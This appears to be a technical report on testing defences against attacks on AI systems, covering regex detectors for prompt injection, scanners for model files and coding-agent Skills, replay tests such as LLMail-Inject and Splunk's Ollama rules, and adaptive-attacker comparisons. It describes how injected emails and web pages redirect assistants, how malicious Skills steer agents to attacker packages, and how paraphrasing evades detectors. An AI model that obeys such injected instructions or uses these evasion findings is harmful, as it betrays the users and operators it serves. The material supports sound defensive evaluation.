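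A signature scanner misses unpublished flaws because it has no entry to match them against. When Zhao and colleagues found 15 potential vulnerabilities in vLLM and SGLang, a version scanner would have reported none of the new ones until someone added them to its list. Once a flaw is published, defenders can use its signature straight away, but attackers can use the description just as soon.

### Matching requests and traffic against rules

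A defence can also apply signatures to the traffic that reaches a model. It usually first converts each request to a standard form, for example by making all letters lower case. It then compares the text with every signature and adds up the severity of the matches. If the total passes a threshold, the defence blocks the request or raises an alert.

A signature rule can be a regular expression, which describes a family of strings, such as any phrase in which a word for "disregard" comes shortly before a word for "instructions". Rules written in YARA, a language that malware analysts use, combine strings or byte patterns with conditions, such as a minimum number of matches. Firewall rules usually concern addresses, ports and paths. A firewall can't check the text of a prompt unless it can decrypt the traffic.

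Rules work well on parts of a request that have a fixed structure. In vLLM, for example, one setting specifies how many answers to produce, and a huge value could exhaust the server's memory. The server rejects values above 16,384 by default, and the developers suggest a limit such as 64 or 128 for public systems. They also recommend restricting downloads of images and other media to a list of approved websites. Both rules define what is allowed and reject everything else, so they don't depend on recognising a particular attack.

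Such a rule is much harder to write for natural language. Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, tested prompt-shield, an open-source detector he develops. He switched off its machine-learning classifier and other experimental detectors, leaving 26 detectors based on regular expressions. The table shows their results on seven public collections of prompts and tasks.

| Collection | Attacks flagged | Detection rate | Harmless items flagged |
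|---|---|---|---|
| deepset | 1 of 60 | 1.7% | 0 of 56 |
| LLMail-Inject | 978 of 1,000 | 97.8% | None in the test |
| AgentDojo | 17 of 35 | 48.6% | 11 of 97 |
| NotInject | None in the test | – | 3 of 339 |
| Open-Prompt-Injection | 128 of 200 | 64.0% | 0 of 8 |
| Garak | 3,294 of 5,968 | 55.2% | None in the test |
| InjecAgent | 1,796 of 2,108 | 85.2% | None in the test |

The same rules caught nearly all the attacks in LLMail-Inject and almost none in deepset. The rules explicitly target direct commands to override earlier instructions, which most LLMail-Inject attacks use, while the deepset attacks are mainly paraphrases. Chance cannot explain the difference, because the 95% Wilson interval for the detection rate is about 97% to 98% for LLMail-Inject and 0.3% to 9% for deepset. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise a 98% detection rate for a product that would miss most paraphrased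 attacks.

Munirathinam did not use the last three collections to design the rules, so they provide a fairer test. The rules detected 63.0% of the 8,276 attacks in these collections, but 72% of the attacks came from Garak, so the combined rate mostly reflects performance on Garak. The rates by type of attack are more informative. The rules caught about 99% of attempts to extract data and 92% of explicit overrides, but only about 37% of subtler attacks, in which the injected instruction resembles a legitimate task. They caught none of the attempts to draw out toxic text by disguising the request as an ordinary task, though Munirathinam considers these outside the scope of an input filter.

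The 200 attacks in Open-Prompt-Injection consist of 40 variations on each of five templates, so they are not independent. The rules caught all 80 attacks from the two templates that contain an explicit override, and 40% of the attacks from each of the other three. The overall detection rate therefore depends mainly on the choice of templates. The collection's eight harmless prompts are too few to establish a useful false-positive rate, since a detector that flags 31% of harmless prompts would still have a 5% chance of flagging none of the eight.

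NotInject provides a better estimate of the false-positive rate because it contains only harmless prompts, chosen for words that often occur in attacks. The rules flagged three of 339, or 0.9%. At the company's gateway, that rate and the combined detection rate of 63% would produce about 8,850 false alerts a day and 63 real ones, a precision of 0.7%. Precision would be higher if ordinary traffic contained fewer confusing phrases, as it might, but it could also be lower. In AgentHarm, a collection of harmful and harmless tasks for AI agents, the rules flagged 32% of the harmless tasks and 25% of the harmful ones. AgentHarm does not test for prompt injection, so the 25% is not a fair detection rate, but the false alerts show how often legitimate administrative requests resemble attacks.

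More general rules catch more attacks but can also raise more false alerts. Munirathinam added a detector that compares the words of a prompt with 187 known attack phrases, allowing for synonyms and inserted words. It uses a method that biologists developed to compare protein and DNA sequences. On deepset, attacks caught rose from one to 14 of 60, with no false alerts among the harmless prompts, but on NotInject, false alerts rose from three to 13. Axelsson described the same trade-off for intrusion detection in the 1990s.

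Munirathinam also tested a combination of detectors on 50 new business documents, 30 of which contained paraphrased injections. The combination caught 22 of the injections, including every attempt at data theft but only one in six attempts to extract the system prompt. The published scores imply that it also flagged two of the 20 harmless documents. One of the detectors, which looks for changes in writing style, caught nothing when used alone on the new documents. It had scored perfectly alongside the regular expressions on an earlier set, but Munirathinam had built that set with the detectors in mind. As the product's developer, he has little reason to exaggerate its failures, but independent testers would need to repeat these experiments before an operator could rely on the exact rates.

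### Inspecting model files and add-ons

Developers often distribute models as pickle files, a Python format for storing objects, and loading such a file can run code hidden inside it. Scanners such as picklescan read the file's instructions without running them and check whether they call any function on a list of dangerous ones. This method is quick and safe, but it can miss a dangerous function that is not on the list. A scanner may also fail to read a damaged or unusual file that Python still loads. Developers can avoid much of the risk by using a format that stores only the model's numbers.

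A model usually comes with other files, such as a wrapper (code that formats the user's question and processes the model's answer) and metadata files that hold its settings. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) built a wrapper that altered answers only when it found a matching value in the metadata. Neither file looked suspicious alone, and the researchers did not change the model's weights. The alteration was harmless, such as adding a visible banner.

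In the main test, which used five models, the altered output appeared in 91–100% of cases without any defence. Scanning the metadata reduced this to 73–80%, and scanning the wrapper reduced it to 71–78%. The researchers conclude that inspecting each file separately reduces the problem but does not solve it.

Even this may overstate the scanners' effect. In another condition, the researchers used digital signing, a cryptographic check that a file has not changed, on the model but not on the wrapper or metadata, which carried the attack. The measured success rate still fell by 12 to 23 percentage points. For all five models, the metadata scan reduced success by exactly 2 points more than signing did, and the wrapper scan by exactly 4 points more. Arif and colleagues say that the formatting and parsing of answers affected the figures, so scanning itself may have contributed only those 2 or 4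 points. Such uniform differences are also surprising for separate measurements.

Signing every file, including the wrapper and metadata, would block the attack, because any change would make the check fail. Unlike scanning, signing does not require a description of malicious content, but it needs a trustworthy original and offers no protection if the attacker signs the files.

Add-ons for coding assistants pose a different problem, because they may contain no code. A Skill is a text file of standing instructions for an AI coding agent, such as which software packages to prefer. In *Trust Me, Import This*, Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2026) wrote malicious Skills that steered agents towards a package of the attacker's choice during ordinary programming tasks. If a developer installed that package, the attacker's code could run on their machine. Across five models and four sets of tasks, the package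 appeared in 21% to 100% of the answers.

The researchers then submitted Skills made for each of the five models to three static scanners. Cisco's Skill Scanner and SkillRisk missed them all. Repello AI's SkillCheck flagged them but rated the risk as low, so an operator who reviewed only serious warnings would probably have installed them. These scanners look for signs such as commands that send data elsewhere, leaked credentials and malicious code, but the Skills contained only what appeared to be professional advice about which package to use.

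Adding a language model to a scanner did not reliably help. Of four tools that did this, only Snyk's Agent Red Teaming detected the Skills. Cisco's scanner missed them even with its optional language model switched on. SandyClaw, a commercial product that runs a Skill in an isolated environment and records what happens, detected them all.

SandyClaw's success may be partly due to signatures, because it applies several sets of rules, including YARA rules, to the behaviour it records. The same kind of rule may fail on the text of a Skill but work on the network requests that result from running it. SandyClaw also uses a language model. Liu and colleagues did not test these components separately, so their comparison cannot show which one made the difference. The comparison also gives no false-positive rates, because it covers only malicious Skills, all made by one method.

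A more specific rule might still have helped. In a separate experiment, the attack stopped working when the researchers removed the package's name from the Skill or obscured it heavily. The agent needed some trace of the name, and its output had to contain the name in full, so a company could check every package an agent recommends against an approved list. This check would block an unapproved package however persuasive the Skill was, but someone would have to review each new package that staff wanted to use.

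### Why signatures remain useful

Signature scanning takes little computing time. Munirathinam's main experiment tested about 2,000 items from six collections with each of four combinations of detectors, and took about four minutes. A company can therefore check every request against signatures before passing a smaller number to a slower model or a person. It can also scan its servers every night and investigate only what has changed.

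Static signatures also give repeatable results. The same software and rules produce the same result on the same data, so a changed result means that one of these has changed. This makes signatures suitable for checking that an update has not broken an existing defence. By contrast, Munirathinam left the machine-learning classifier out of the larger comparison partly because its output varied between runs and between types of hardware.

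An analyst can usually see why a rule matched, because the alert can show the rule and the words or version number that triggered it, whereas a classifier may provide only a score. This also makes a bad rule easier to correct. Organisations can share rules, so one company's investigation can protect others that have never seen the attack.

Variation in an attack does not always defeat a signature. In *The Infinite Mutation Engine?*, Hortea, Varlese and colleagues (2026) studied whether a language model could produce malicious programs that had no fixed pattern. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to generate 200 versions of a program that finds files, encrypts them and sends them to another machine. Half the prompts described only what the program should do. The other half also told the model to vary its code and included a record of previous versions. Automatic tests rejected code that did not work,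 and the researchers ran everything in isolation on dummy files.

The instruction to vary the code had a large effect. Hortea and colleagues scored the difference between two programs from 0 to 1, based on how much of one program's structure would have to change to produce the other. The average difference rose from 0.085 to 0.38 for the script that joined the program's parts together, and from 0.38 to 0.43 for the encryption code. At three of the four stages (finding files, encrypting them and joining the parts), a program for grouping similar files left about 90% of the varied samples ungrouped.

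Simple signatures did much better. The researchers split the code into tokens, such as names and symbols, and searched for sequences of up to ten tokens that many samples shared. They excluded sequences made entirely of the programming language's own words and symbols. For the code that sent the files and the script that joined the parts, a single sequence appeared in all 100 samples, with or without the instruction to vary. At the other stages, at most three rules covered every sample. Encryption needed three rules for the ordinary samples and only two for the varied ones.

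The rules worked because the model varied the code inside each part but never changed the connections between parts, including file names, function names and the order of certain inputs. These stayed the same partly because the experiment required separately generated parts to fit together. An attacker with a different design would probably use other names, so the rules would identify programs from this system, not malicious code from language models in general. Hortea and colleagues expect signatures to be less effective when a model writes the whole program in one piece.

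The 100% figure is also a best case, because the researchers chose the rules after seeing all the samples and measured coverage on those same samples. They did not report how often the rules matched harmless programs, and a short sequence could be common in legitimate code. A stricter test would derive the rules from early samples, then apply them to later ones and to a large collection of ordinary software.

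Signature matching is easier with program code than with prompts. Parts of a program must refer to each other by exact names or the program fails, which gives a signature something stable to match. A prompt can work without any particular word, so the stable evidence of prompt injection is more likely to lie outside the wording, such as an unapproved web address that the model tries to contact or an unauthorised package.

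## What replaying recorded attacks shows

A replay test sends recorded attacks to the running system and checks which ones the defences detect. Scanning can find an outdated server or a suspicious phrase, but it can't show whether an attack would raise an alert. Testers make several choices when running a replay test, and each can change the result.

### The steps of a replay test

Suppose the company with the AI assistant wants to know whether its defences would detect prompt injection. Its testers first choose recorded attacks, which may come from a public collection, an earlier incident or a catalogue such as ATLAS. They label each attack with its type, its requests and its intended effect, such as making the assistant send a file to an outside address. They also note which attacks are versions of one another, since these are not independent cases.

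The testers then build an isolated copy of the system. They need to give it the same software versions, filter thresholds and log settings as the original, or they will be testing a different system. Its files and accounts should be dummies, and its email tool should record messages instead of sending them. If the company also wants to test how its staff respond, alerts from the copy must reach the same screens as real ones.

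Next, the testers add harmless traffic, because without it they cannot measure the false-positive rate. A detector may also perform better on an idle system than on a busy one. *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* cites a comparison of commercial products in which some detectors missed attacks when the network was heavily loaded. The harmless traffic should include requests that resemble attacks, such as an employee asking the assistant to explain prompt injection.

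The testers replay the attacks in their original order and with their original timing, since some attacks depend on these. They may have to change other details, such as an expired key in a recorded request, which would make the request fail for a reason unrelated to the defence under test. They also note when each attack starts and ends.

The testers must then decide which alerts belong to which attacks. In the evaluation by Lippmann and colleagues, an alert counted as a detection if it named the right machine and came during the attack or within 60 seconds of it. Matching by time alone would credit detectors for coincidences. Suppose the company's detector raises 500 false alerts a day at random times and each attack lasts one minute. With 60 seconds of leeway on either side, each attack has a three-minute window, and the chance that at least one false alert falls inside it is about 65%.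 A detector that missed every attack would therefore appear to catch nearly two-thirds of them. Testers can avoid most of these coincidences by also matching on the user's key or the request's ID.

The testers also check whether each attack still worked, for example by looking for the stolen file in the dummy email tool's records. An attack that worked last year may fail against a newer model, and the same attack may work in one run and fail in the next. The testers record whether the attack worked separately from how the defence responded, because a failed attack can still deserve an alert.

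Each attack then falls into one of four groups, depending on whether it worked and whether it raised an alert. Attacks that worked without raising an alert are the most urgent to investigate. The testers can use these groups to calculate one detection rate for all attempts and another for the successful ones. They can calculate the false-positive rate from the harmless traffic.

### The DARPA evaluations

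Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, carried out most of these steps for DARPA in 1998 and 1999. For the second evaluation, Lippmann and colleagues built an isolated network that imitated an air force base. Software simulated the traffic of hundreds of users on thousands of machines while the researchers launched more than 200 attacks of 58 types. They recorded the network traffic and system logs, and eight research groups ran their detectors on the recordings. The groups tuned their detectors on three weeks of data with labelled attacks, then tested them on two weeks of unlabelled data. This was closer to log replay than to attack replay, because the groups never ran their detectors on live attacks.

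Lippmann and colleagues compared the detectors at a limit of ten false alarms a day. The best detector in each category of attack caught an average of 72% of old, undisguised attacks, but only 19% of new ones. No detector caught any attack from ten of the 58 types. Some detectors had no rule for the attack, some had a rule that matched rapid probes of the network but not slow ones, and some did not monitor the protocol that the attack used. Each failure needs a different fix, so these explanations were probably more useful to developers than the overall scores.

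In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000), McHugh criticised the evaluations, mainly the first. Lincoln Laboratory had used artificial traffic to protect privacy, and McHugh found no published evidence that detectors would raise false alarms on it at the same rate as on real traffic. Real networks carry a lot of odd but legitimate data, such as floods of messages from badly written software, and a detector might reasonably flag some of it.

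The artificial network also carried little traffic. On the four days of training data that McHugh examined, traffic averaged between 9 and 51 kilobits per second, while one university building with about 100 workstations averaged about 500. He expected false alarms to increase in proportion to traffic. If so, a detector that raised ten a day at 40 kilobits per second would raise about 125 a day at 500. Lippmann and colleagues also thought the low volume of traffic and the chance to tune the detectors on similar data probably explained the low false-alarm rates.

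McHugh also considered the mixture of attacks unrealistic. The first evaluation contained 64 probes and 114 attempts by ordinary users to gain administrator privileges, although probes were by far the most common attacks in practice. An overall detection rate for this mixture would therefore not predict performance on a real network. Most of the attacks targeted a few machines, so a developer could have reduced false alarms by ignoring the other machines, though McHugh did not accuse anyone of doing this.

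He also pointed out that testers and developers must agree on what counts as an attack. A probe may be preparation for a break-in or part of normal network use, and a detector can't tell the difference until something more harmful happens. The company's testers would have the same difficulty with a user who asks the assistant to list its tools. If they label the request an attack but the detector's developers consider it harmless, the detector will get a worse score even though it worked as intended.

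Lincoln Laboratory continued this work. *Extending the DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluations*, by Haines, Rossey and Lippmann, describes LARIAT, a later test network they built to make such evaluations simpler.

### Arsenal

Arsenal, MITRE's plug-in for CALDERA, emulates attacks on machine-learning systems. MITRE developed it with Microsoft so that security teams could imitate attacks without a deep background in AI (MITRE, 2023). CALDERA automates the attacker's steps, and Arsenal adds attacks from Counterfit, Microsoft's library of ways to manipulate AI models. At its release, Arsenal had a limited number of attacker profiles, based on public information.

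MITRE's *ARSENAL* documentation describes a short campaign in which each step uses information from the one before. Arsenal first looks for machines that run TorchServe, a program for serving models, and finds out which model files they use. It then gains access to the endpoint that returns the model's predictions and passes its address to Counterfit, which attacks the model. This gives the defender several chances to notice the attacker, who may be detected during the search for servers even if the attack on the model is missed.

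Arsenal supplies only the attacks for a replay test. A security team would still need to add harmless traffic, collect the alerts and match them to Arsenal's actions. The text and image attacks in Counterfit differ from prompt injection, so a company with an AI assistant would need other recordings as well.

### Splunk's detection rules for Ollama

Splunk sells software that collects logs from many machines and searches them for signs of attack. Splunk's *Analytics Story* on Ollama lists eight detection rules, which engineers can test by replaying logs.

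Splunk's *Detection* page on endpoint scanning describes one such rule. The rule extracts each request's reply code, time taken, sender's address, type and path from Ollama's log, then groups the requests by sender in five-minute periods. It fires if a sender has made more than 120 requests to at least three different paths in one period. Two paths are enough if some of the requests asked only for a reply's headers, which is common in scanning. A scanner that tried only a few well-known paths would probably stay below the threshold, much as slow probes did in the DARPA evaluation.

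To test a rule, an engineer uses a script to load a recorded log into Splunk and checks whether the rule fires. Splunk provides two recorded Ollama logs, dated 5 October 2025, which contain errors, system messages and requests. Their description doesn't name any attack techniques. A pass therefore shows that a rule can read the log and find the activity it looks for, but doesn't measure how often the rule detects attacks.

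The table gives the main condition that triggers each rule and the test status that Splunk published on the date shown.

| Rule | Main trigger | Test status |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoint scan | Over 120 requests to several paths from one sender in 5 minutes | Passing, 1 December 2026 |
| Excessive requests | Over 120 requests from one sender in 5 minutes | Passing, 1 December 2026 |
| Network connectivity | More than 3 network warnings in 5 minutes | Passing, 27 November 2026 |
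| Memory exhaustion | More than 5 model processes, more than 10 related log entries or a buffer above 400 MiB in 5 minutes | Passing, 27 November 2026 |
| Prompt injection | Over 170 requests from one sender in 10 minutes that each took more than 30 seconds | Experimental, failing, 10 July 2026 |
| Model theft | Any request that took more than 55 seconds | Experimental, failing, 10 July 2026 |
| Service crash | More than one error or shutdown message from one server in the hour of logs searched | Experimental, failing, 10 July 2026 |
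| Code execution through model loading | Any error message about a model or the process that runs it | Experimental, failing, 12 July 2026 |

The statuses of the failing rules are several months older than the others, so Splunk may have fixed some of those rules since. A failed test also does not prove that a rule would miss a real attack, because the recording may not contain the activity the rule is meant to detect.

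Splunk makes modest claims about what the rules that pass can detect. It warns that a burst of requests does not establish malicious intent, and gives a similar warning about network errors. It also notes that loading an ordinary large model can trigger the memory rule. The endpoint-scan rule fires only when the excessive-requests rule does, because both require more than 120 requests from one sender in five minutes, so alerts from both may be only one piece of evidence.

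The prompt-injection rule is based on the idea that complicated malicious prompts take longer to process. It fires only when more than 170 requests in a ten-minute period take over 30 seconds each. That is at least 85 minutes of processing, so about nine long requests would have to be running at once, on average. A single email with a hidden instruction would not trigger the rule, but a batch job that summarises long documents could. Splunk lists batch jobs, long texts and slow machines among known causes of false alarms. The rule rates every alert as critical, because its critical level starts at 50 long requests and it never fires below 171. Its search leaves out one of the two endpoints named in its description, and replaying an attack on that endpoint would reveal the mistake.

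The other failing rules also use indirect evidence. Splunk describes the model-theft rule as detecting repeated requests for a model's details, but the rule does not check the request path. It selects slow requests instead, although a server can usually return such details quickly. The code-execution rule fires on a single loading error, which Splunk acknowledges could come from an interrupted download or a full disk. Splunk also says that ordinary restarts may trigger the crash rule.

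Ollama's logs usually leave out the text of prompts, which is one reason to use timing instead of content. Splunk describes how one of its researchers attacked a model in an isolated lab with the open-source testing tool Promptfoo and collected the logs. To record the prompts, the researcher had to install a particular version of Ollama and use the most detailed log setting, then run scripts to make the logs searchable. A rule written for those logs could pass every log replay and still find nothing on an ordinary Ollama server, which would never write the lines the rule searches for.

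A rule that matches an attack may still not produce a timely alert. Splunk's Ollama rules are off by default. When an operator turns them on, they run once an hour on log entries between 10 and 70 minutes old, so evidence of an attack can go unchecked for more than an hour. A match adds to a risk score rather than notifying an analyst directly.

### The LLMail-Inject competition

Replaying attacks on language models requires a large collection of recorded attacks. For *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) gathered one by running a public competition in which 839 participants made 461,640 attempts to attack a simulated email assistant, using 208,095 different prompts.

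Each participant wrote an email that the organisers added to the assistant's mailbox. A simulated user then asked the assistant to summarise recent messages or answer a question about them. To succeed, the email had to reach the model, escape detection and make the model send a specified message to a specified address, although the user had not asked for this. The four levels differed in how many emails the model read and how it found them. At the highest level, the participant also had to steal a profit forecast from another email.

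The assistant ran on one of two models, Microsoft's Phi-3-medium or OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, behind one of these defences:

- Spotlighting, which marks the emails as data and tells the model not to follow instructions in them. It tries to prevent attacks and raises no alerts.
- Prompt Shield, a Microsoft text classifier that companies use in real products.
- An LLM judge, a language model with instructions to look for prompt injection.
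- TaskTracker, which compares a model's internal activity before and after it reads the emails and looks for signs that its task has changed.
- All of these together.

Participants knew how the defences worked. After each attempt, they learned whether their email had reached the model, whether a detector had flagged it and whether the model had used its email tool correctly, but they could not see the assistant's answer. They could try again without penalty.

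The first phase ran from 9 December 2024 to 3 February 2025 and received 370,724 attempts. The organisers then strengthened the defences. They updated the classifier and the models behind TaskTracker, and rewrote the judge's instructions using attacks it had missed. They also gave the assistant stricter instructions, removed special formatting symbols from emails and blocked sentences that resembled earlier attacks. The second phase ran from 13 March to 17 April 2025 and received 90,916 attempts.

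Fewer than 1% of attempts in the first phase succeeded completely. Testers should also check whether an attack worked, because the detection rate can depend on it. Defences flagged about 50% of all the emails that reached the model, but about 83% of those that made the model use the email tool. Both rates would be higher without the attempts against spotlighting, which could not flag anything. Emails that escaped detection made the model use the tool only 4% of the time, compared with 19% for flagged emails. Disguising an instruction well enough to fool a detector may also make it too obscure for the model to follow.

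### Detection of the replayed attacks

After the competition, Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed the prompts that had made a model use the email tool (25,323 from the first phase and 3,688 from the second). Because all of these attacks had worked at least that far, ineffective ones could not distort the results. The table shows each detector's recall.

| Detector | First-phase attacks | Second-phase attacks |
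|---|---|---|
| Text classifier, first version | 60.4% | 42.5% |
| Text classifier, second version | 67.8% | 48.7% |
| TaskTracker with Phi-3 | 76.1% | 89.6% |
| TaskTracker with Phi-3.5 MoE | 94.9% | 99.1% |
| TaskTracker with Phi-4 | 88.1% | 99.8% |
| LLM judge | 99.4% | 96.5% |

Both versions of the text classifier caught far fewer of the attacks in the second phase than in the first. The judge did better than the classifier in both phases, but its miss rate rose from 0.6% to 3.5%, while TaskTracker improved. The second-phase attacks were probably harder to recognise from their wording, since participants had to avoid sentences that resembled earlier ones. A successful injection still had to change what the model was doing, which is what TaskTracker measures. The comparison is not exact, because the second phase used only the two simpler levels.

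Many of the attacks read like ordinary work emails, which also contain requests and instructions. This may explain the classifier's low recall. Surprisingly, though, Munirathinam's regular expressions caught 97.8% of 1,000 attacks from the same competition. The two tests probably used different kinds of prompt from the collection, because Abdelnabi and colleagues counted only prompts that had made a model use the tool. A score on LLMail-Inject is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester says which part of the collection it covers.

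Another measure of each defence is how many attempts attackers needed to beat it. Teams that eventually beat the text classifier made an average of 89 unsuccessful attempts first, compared with 159 for TaskTracker and 506 for the judge. These averages exclude teams that never succeeded, so they understate how hard the defences were to beat. Results also varied widely between teams, with the spread around each average larger than the average itself. A person might take days to make 506 attempts, but a program could make them much faster.

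### Combining defences

Combining defences made the competition harder. At the highest level, 60% of the teams that tried to attack GPT-4o-mini behind the text classifier succeeded. The figure was 53% for spotlighting, 44% for TaskTracker, 32% for the judge and 17% for all the defences together. In the second phase, nobody beat the full combination on GPT-4o-mini.

In the replay, the benefit of combining detectors depended on which ones the researchers chose. The first text classifier and TaskTracker with Phi-3 together caught 89.0% of first-phase attacks, much more than either did alone. If their misses had been independent, they would have caught 90.5%, so they mostly missed different attacks. The judge alone had a recall of 99.4%. Adding the classifier and two versions of TaskTracker raised this only to 99.8%, although that cut the number of missed attacks from about 150 to about 50.

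Using more detectors also produces more false alarms. When the researchers set up the competition, they used synthetic emails and an earlier test set to keep each detector's false-positive rate below 5%. The replayed detectors raised no false alarms on synthetic emails. The researchers also tried 1,000 real emails from the energy company Enron, which were longer and less tidy. The text classifier flagged none of them, but the judge flagged 5.0%, the two versions of TaskTracker flagged 4.0% and 5.7%, and the combination flagged 10.0%. Abdelnabi and colleagues consider 10% too high for real use without further adjustment.

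These rates could reverse the ranking of the detectors. At the company's gateway, with 100 attacks among 1,000,000 daily requests, the judge would catch about 99 attacks but raise about 50,000 false alerts. The text classifier would catch only about 60, but by the rule of three its false-positive rate is at most about 0.3%, or 3,000 false alerts a day. At least about 2% of the classifier's alerts would be real attacks, compared with 0.2% of the judge's. The estimate for the classifier is less certain because its threshold in the replay may have differed from its threshold in the Enron test. Old business emails may also be a poor guide to requests at a modern company.

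### Blocking earlier attacks and their paraphrases

The blocklist in the second phase was an attempt to use recorded attacks to detect attacks with new wording. An ordinary blocklist of this kind converts each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and blocks any new sentence whose embedding is close enough to that of a known attack. Using the same distance limit for every sentence works poorly because some sentences can vary more than others without changing their meaning.

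Abdelnabi and colleagues gave each attack sentence its own limit. For each sentence, a language model wrote k paraphrases, and the researchers measured how far each was from the original. They then chose α, the share of paraphrases they were willing to miss, and set the limit at this position in the list of distances, counting from the smallest:

⌈(1 − α)(k + 1)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. With 99 paraphrases and α = 5%, the limit is the 95th smallest distance. The blocklist blocks any new sentence within that distance of the original.

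This method comes from conformal prediction, a way of setting thresholds with a known error rate. If the same language model writes another paraphrase in the same way, the blocklist will block it at least 95% of the time on average. The guarantee does not apply if a person rewrites the attack or invents a different one. It also does not limit false alarms, because a sentence whose paraphrases vary widely gets a looser threshold, which may also block harmless text.

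The competition can't show how well the blocklist worked, because the organisers changed several defences at once. Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that running a separate competition for each change was not feasible. Replaying the second-phase attacks against an unchanged detector provides some evidence that the attacks became harder. The first text classifier was not updated, so an update can't explain its fall from 60.4% to 42.5%.

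### Replaying the attacks on later models

Abdelnabi and colleagues also replayed the collected attacks, unchanged, on models that the competition had not used. The attacks succeeded 58% of the time against GPT-4o, 47% against GPT-5 mini, 32% against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, and 22.8% against GPT-5 with a high reasoning setting. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may not apply to newer ones.

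Some of these models had looked much safer on standard benchmarks. Attacks on Meta SecAlign succeeded less than 5% of the time on earlier benchmarks, and attacks on GPT-5 succeeded no more than 0.2% of the time on agent benchmarks. Those benchmarks often generate attacks from a few templates, whereas people in the competition had spent months refining theirs. A replay test can therefore give very different results depending on who wrote the recorded attacks and how hard they tried.

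All the attacks in the competition had nearly the same goal, to make an assistant send an email. To test whether they would work elsewhere, the researchers tried them on a simple coding agent that also had an email tool, where 37% succeeded against GPT-4o. They also used a language model to rewrite successful attacks for other goals. Of these, 28% made GPT-4o upload a file and 45% made it delete calendar entries. This suggests that the collection is useful beyond email, but the demonstrations were small and measured how the model behaved, not whether a detector flagged the attacks.

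In a further experiment, GPT-5.4 wrote 500 new attacks from a list of 12 techniques found in the successful second-phase prompts. Of these, 90 succeeded against GPT-5.4-mini and 10 against GPT-5.2. The researchers did not revise the attacks that failed, so a persistent attacker would probably do better. A company could add variety to its replay tests in the same way, although the new attacks would still follow techniques that people had already used.

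### What a successful replay test establishes

If a replayed attack produces the right alert on an analyst's screen, every part of the alert path has worked. The server wrote the log, the collection software forwarded it, the rule found the relevant field and the alert reached the right person. Neither a scan nor a log replay tests all of this. The company could replay one attack for each rule every night and after each software update. If an alert that appeared yesterday is missing today, something in the path has probably broken. This check needs only a few attacks because it tests whether the path works and doesn't estimate a detection rate.

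Estimating the detection rate for future attacks is much harder. The company can make the test more realistic by tuning its detectors on older attacks and replaying only newer ones. Abdelnabi and colleagues also recommend keeping each team's attacks together when splitting their collection, so that near-copies of one attack do not appear in both the tuning data and the test. Even then, the test covers only attacks that somebody has noticed and saved, so detectors with a perfect score could still miss any share of the attacks of a kind that nobody has recorded. In the DARPA evaluation, even the best detectors missed about four in five of the new attacks.

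## Tests in which the attacker adapts to the defence

Testers can estimate how far a fixed set of attacks overstates a defence's protection by measuring the attack success rate twice, first with the fixed set and then with an adaptive attacker. The estimate is the difference between the two rates.

### Designing the comparison

*BrowseSafe++* (2026) describes such a test for AI agents that browse the web. The researchers define what counts as a successful attack before they begin. They first try an injection exactly as it appears on a web page. If it fails, one program analyses the failure and another revises the injection. They reset the agent's environment to the same saved state before every attempt, so that one attempt cannot affect the next. The test stops when the attack succeeds or the attempts run out.

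The gap means little if anything other than the attacker differs between the two halves of the test. The attacker's goal must be the same in both, since making an assistant mention a product may be easier than making it send money. The user's tasks and the model must also stay the same, because some tasks leave more room for an injection and some models resist injections even without a defence.

The number of attempts is easier to overlook. An attacker with 50 attempts at each case may succeed more often than a fixed set with one attack per case simply because it has more chances. A fairer fixed test would use 50 different recorded attacks on each case. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) gives competing attacks the same number of attempts for this reason. Limiting attempts also reflects the constraints on a real attacker, who must pay for requests and risks attracting attention by repeating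 suspicious ones.

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li kept the 21 scenarios, the attackers, the defending models and the scoring fixed. When they counted only the attacker's first turn, 0–1% of attacks succeeded, so a test that stopped there would make every defending model look nearly perfect.

Testers also need to state what the attacker knows. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), which proposes a defence that rewrites prompts, distinguishes attackers who are unaware of a defence from those who know that one is active but don't know its exact rules. Its experiments use fixed attacks, so they cover only the unaware attacker. Fixed attacks are still a useful first test. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) argues that strength against adaptive attacks does not excuse a defence's failure against publicly available ones. A company could therefore start with the fixed test, which takes less work, and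 run the adaptive test only on defences that pass.

### Seven defences on two small models

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model uses tools to carry out simulated tasks such as banking and booking travel. The injected instructions are in the data the tools return. Each model was tested alone and with seven defences, including filters, reminders in the prompt and extra training.

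For each defence, they took the highest success rate of any fixed attack and the highest of any adaptive attack. On Qwen3-4B, these rates averaged 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive attacks, a gap of 20.1 percentage points. The gap on Llama-3.1-8B was 11.5 points.

The two halves of the test used different cases, which makes these gaps less certain. The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases, but the adaptive attacks ran on only 40 because they take a lot of resources to run. He and colleagues chose cases in which a fixed attack had already succeeded against the undefended model, which probably raised the adaptive rates. The small sample may have raised them too. A measured rate of 40% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points with 40 cases and 2 with 420, so the highest of six adaptive results is more likely to be high by chance.

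Averaged over all the attacks, the success rate on undefended Qwen3-4B was 33.3% for fixed attacks and 32.1% for adaptive ones, a rough indication that the two sets were about equally severe. With PIGuard, a filter that looks for injected text, the average rose from 3.3% for fixed attacks to 33.8% for adaptive ones, so on these cases PIGuard gave no measurable protection against adaptive attackers. With MELON, which runs the model a second time and compares its actions, the average rose from 3.9% to 20.8%. It hardly changed with spotlighting, which had already performed poorly against fixed attacks. The choice of cases affected all these results, so it is unlikely to explain why the largest increases occurred in defences that had looked strong.

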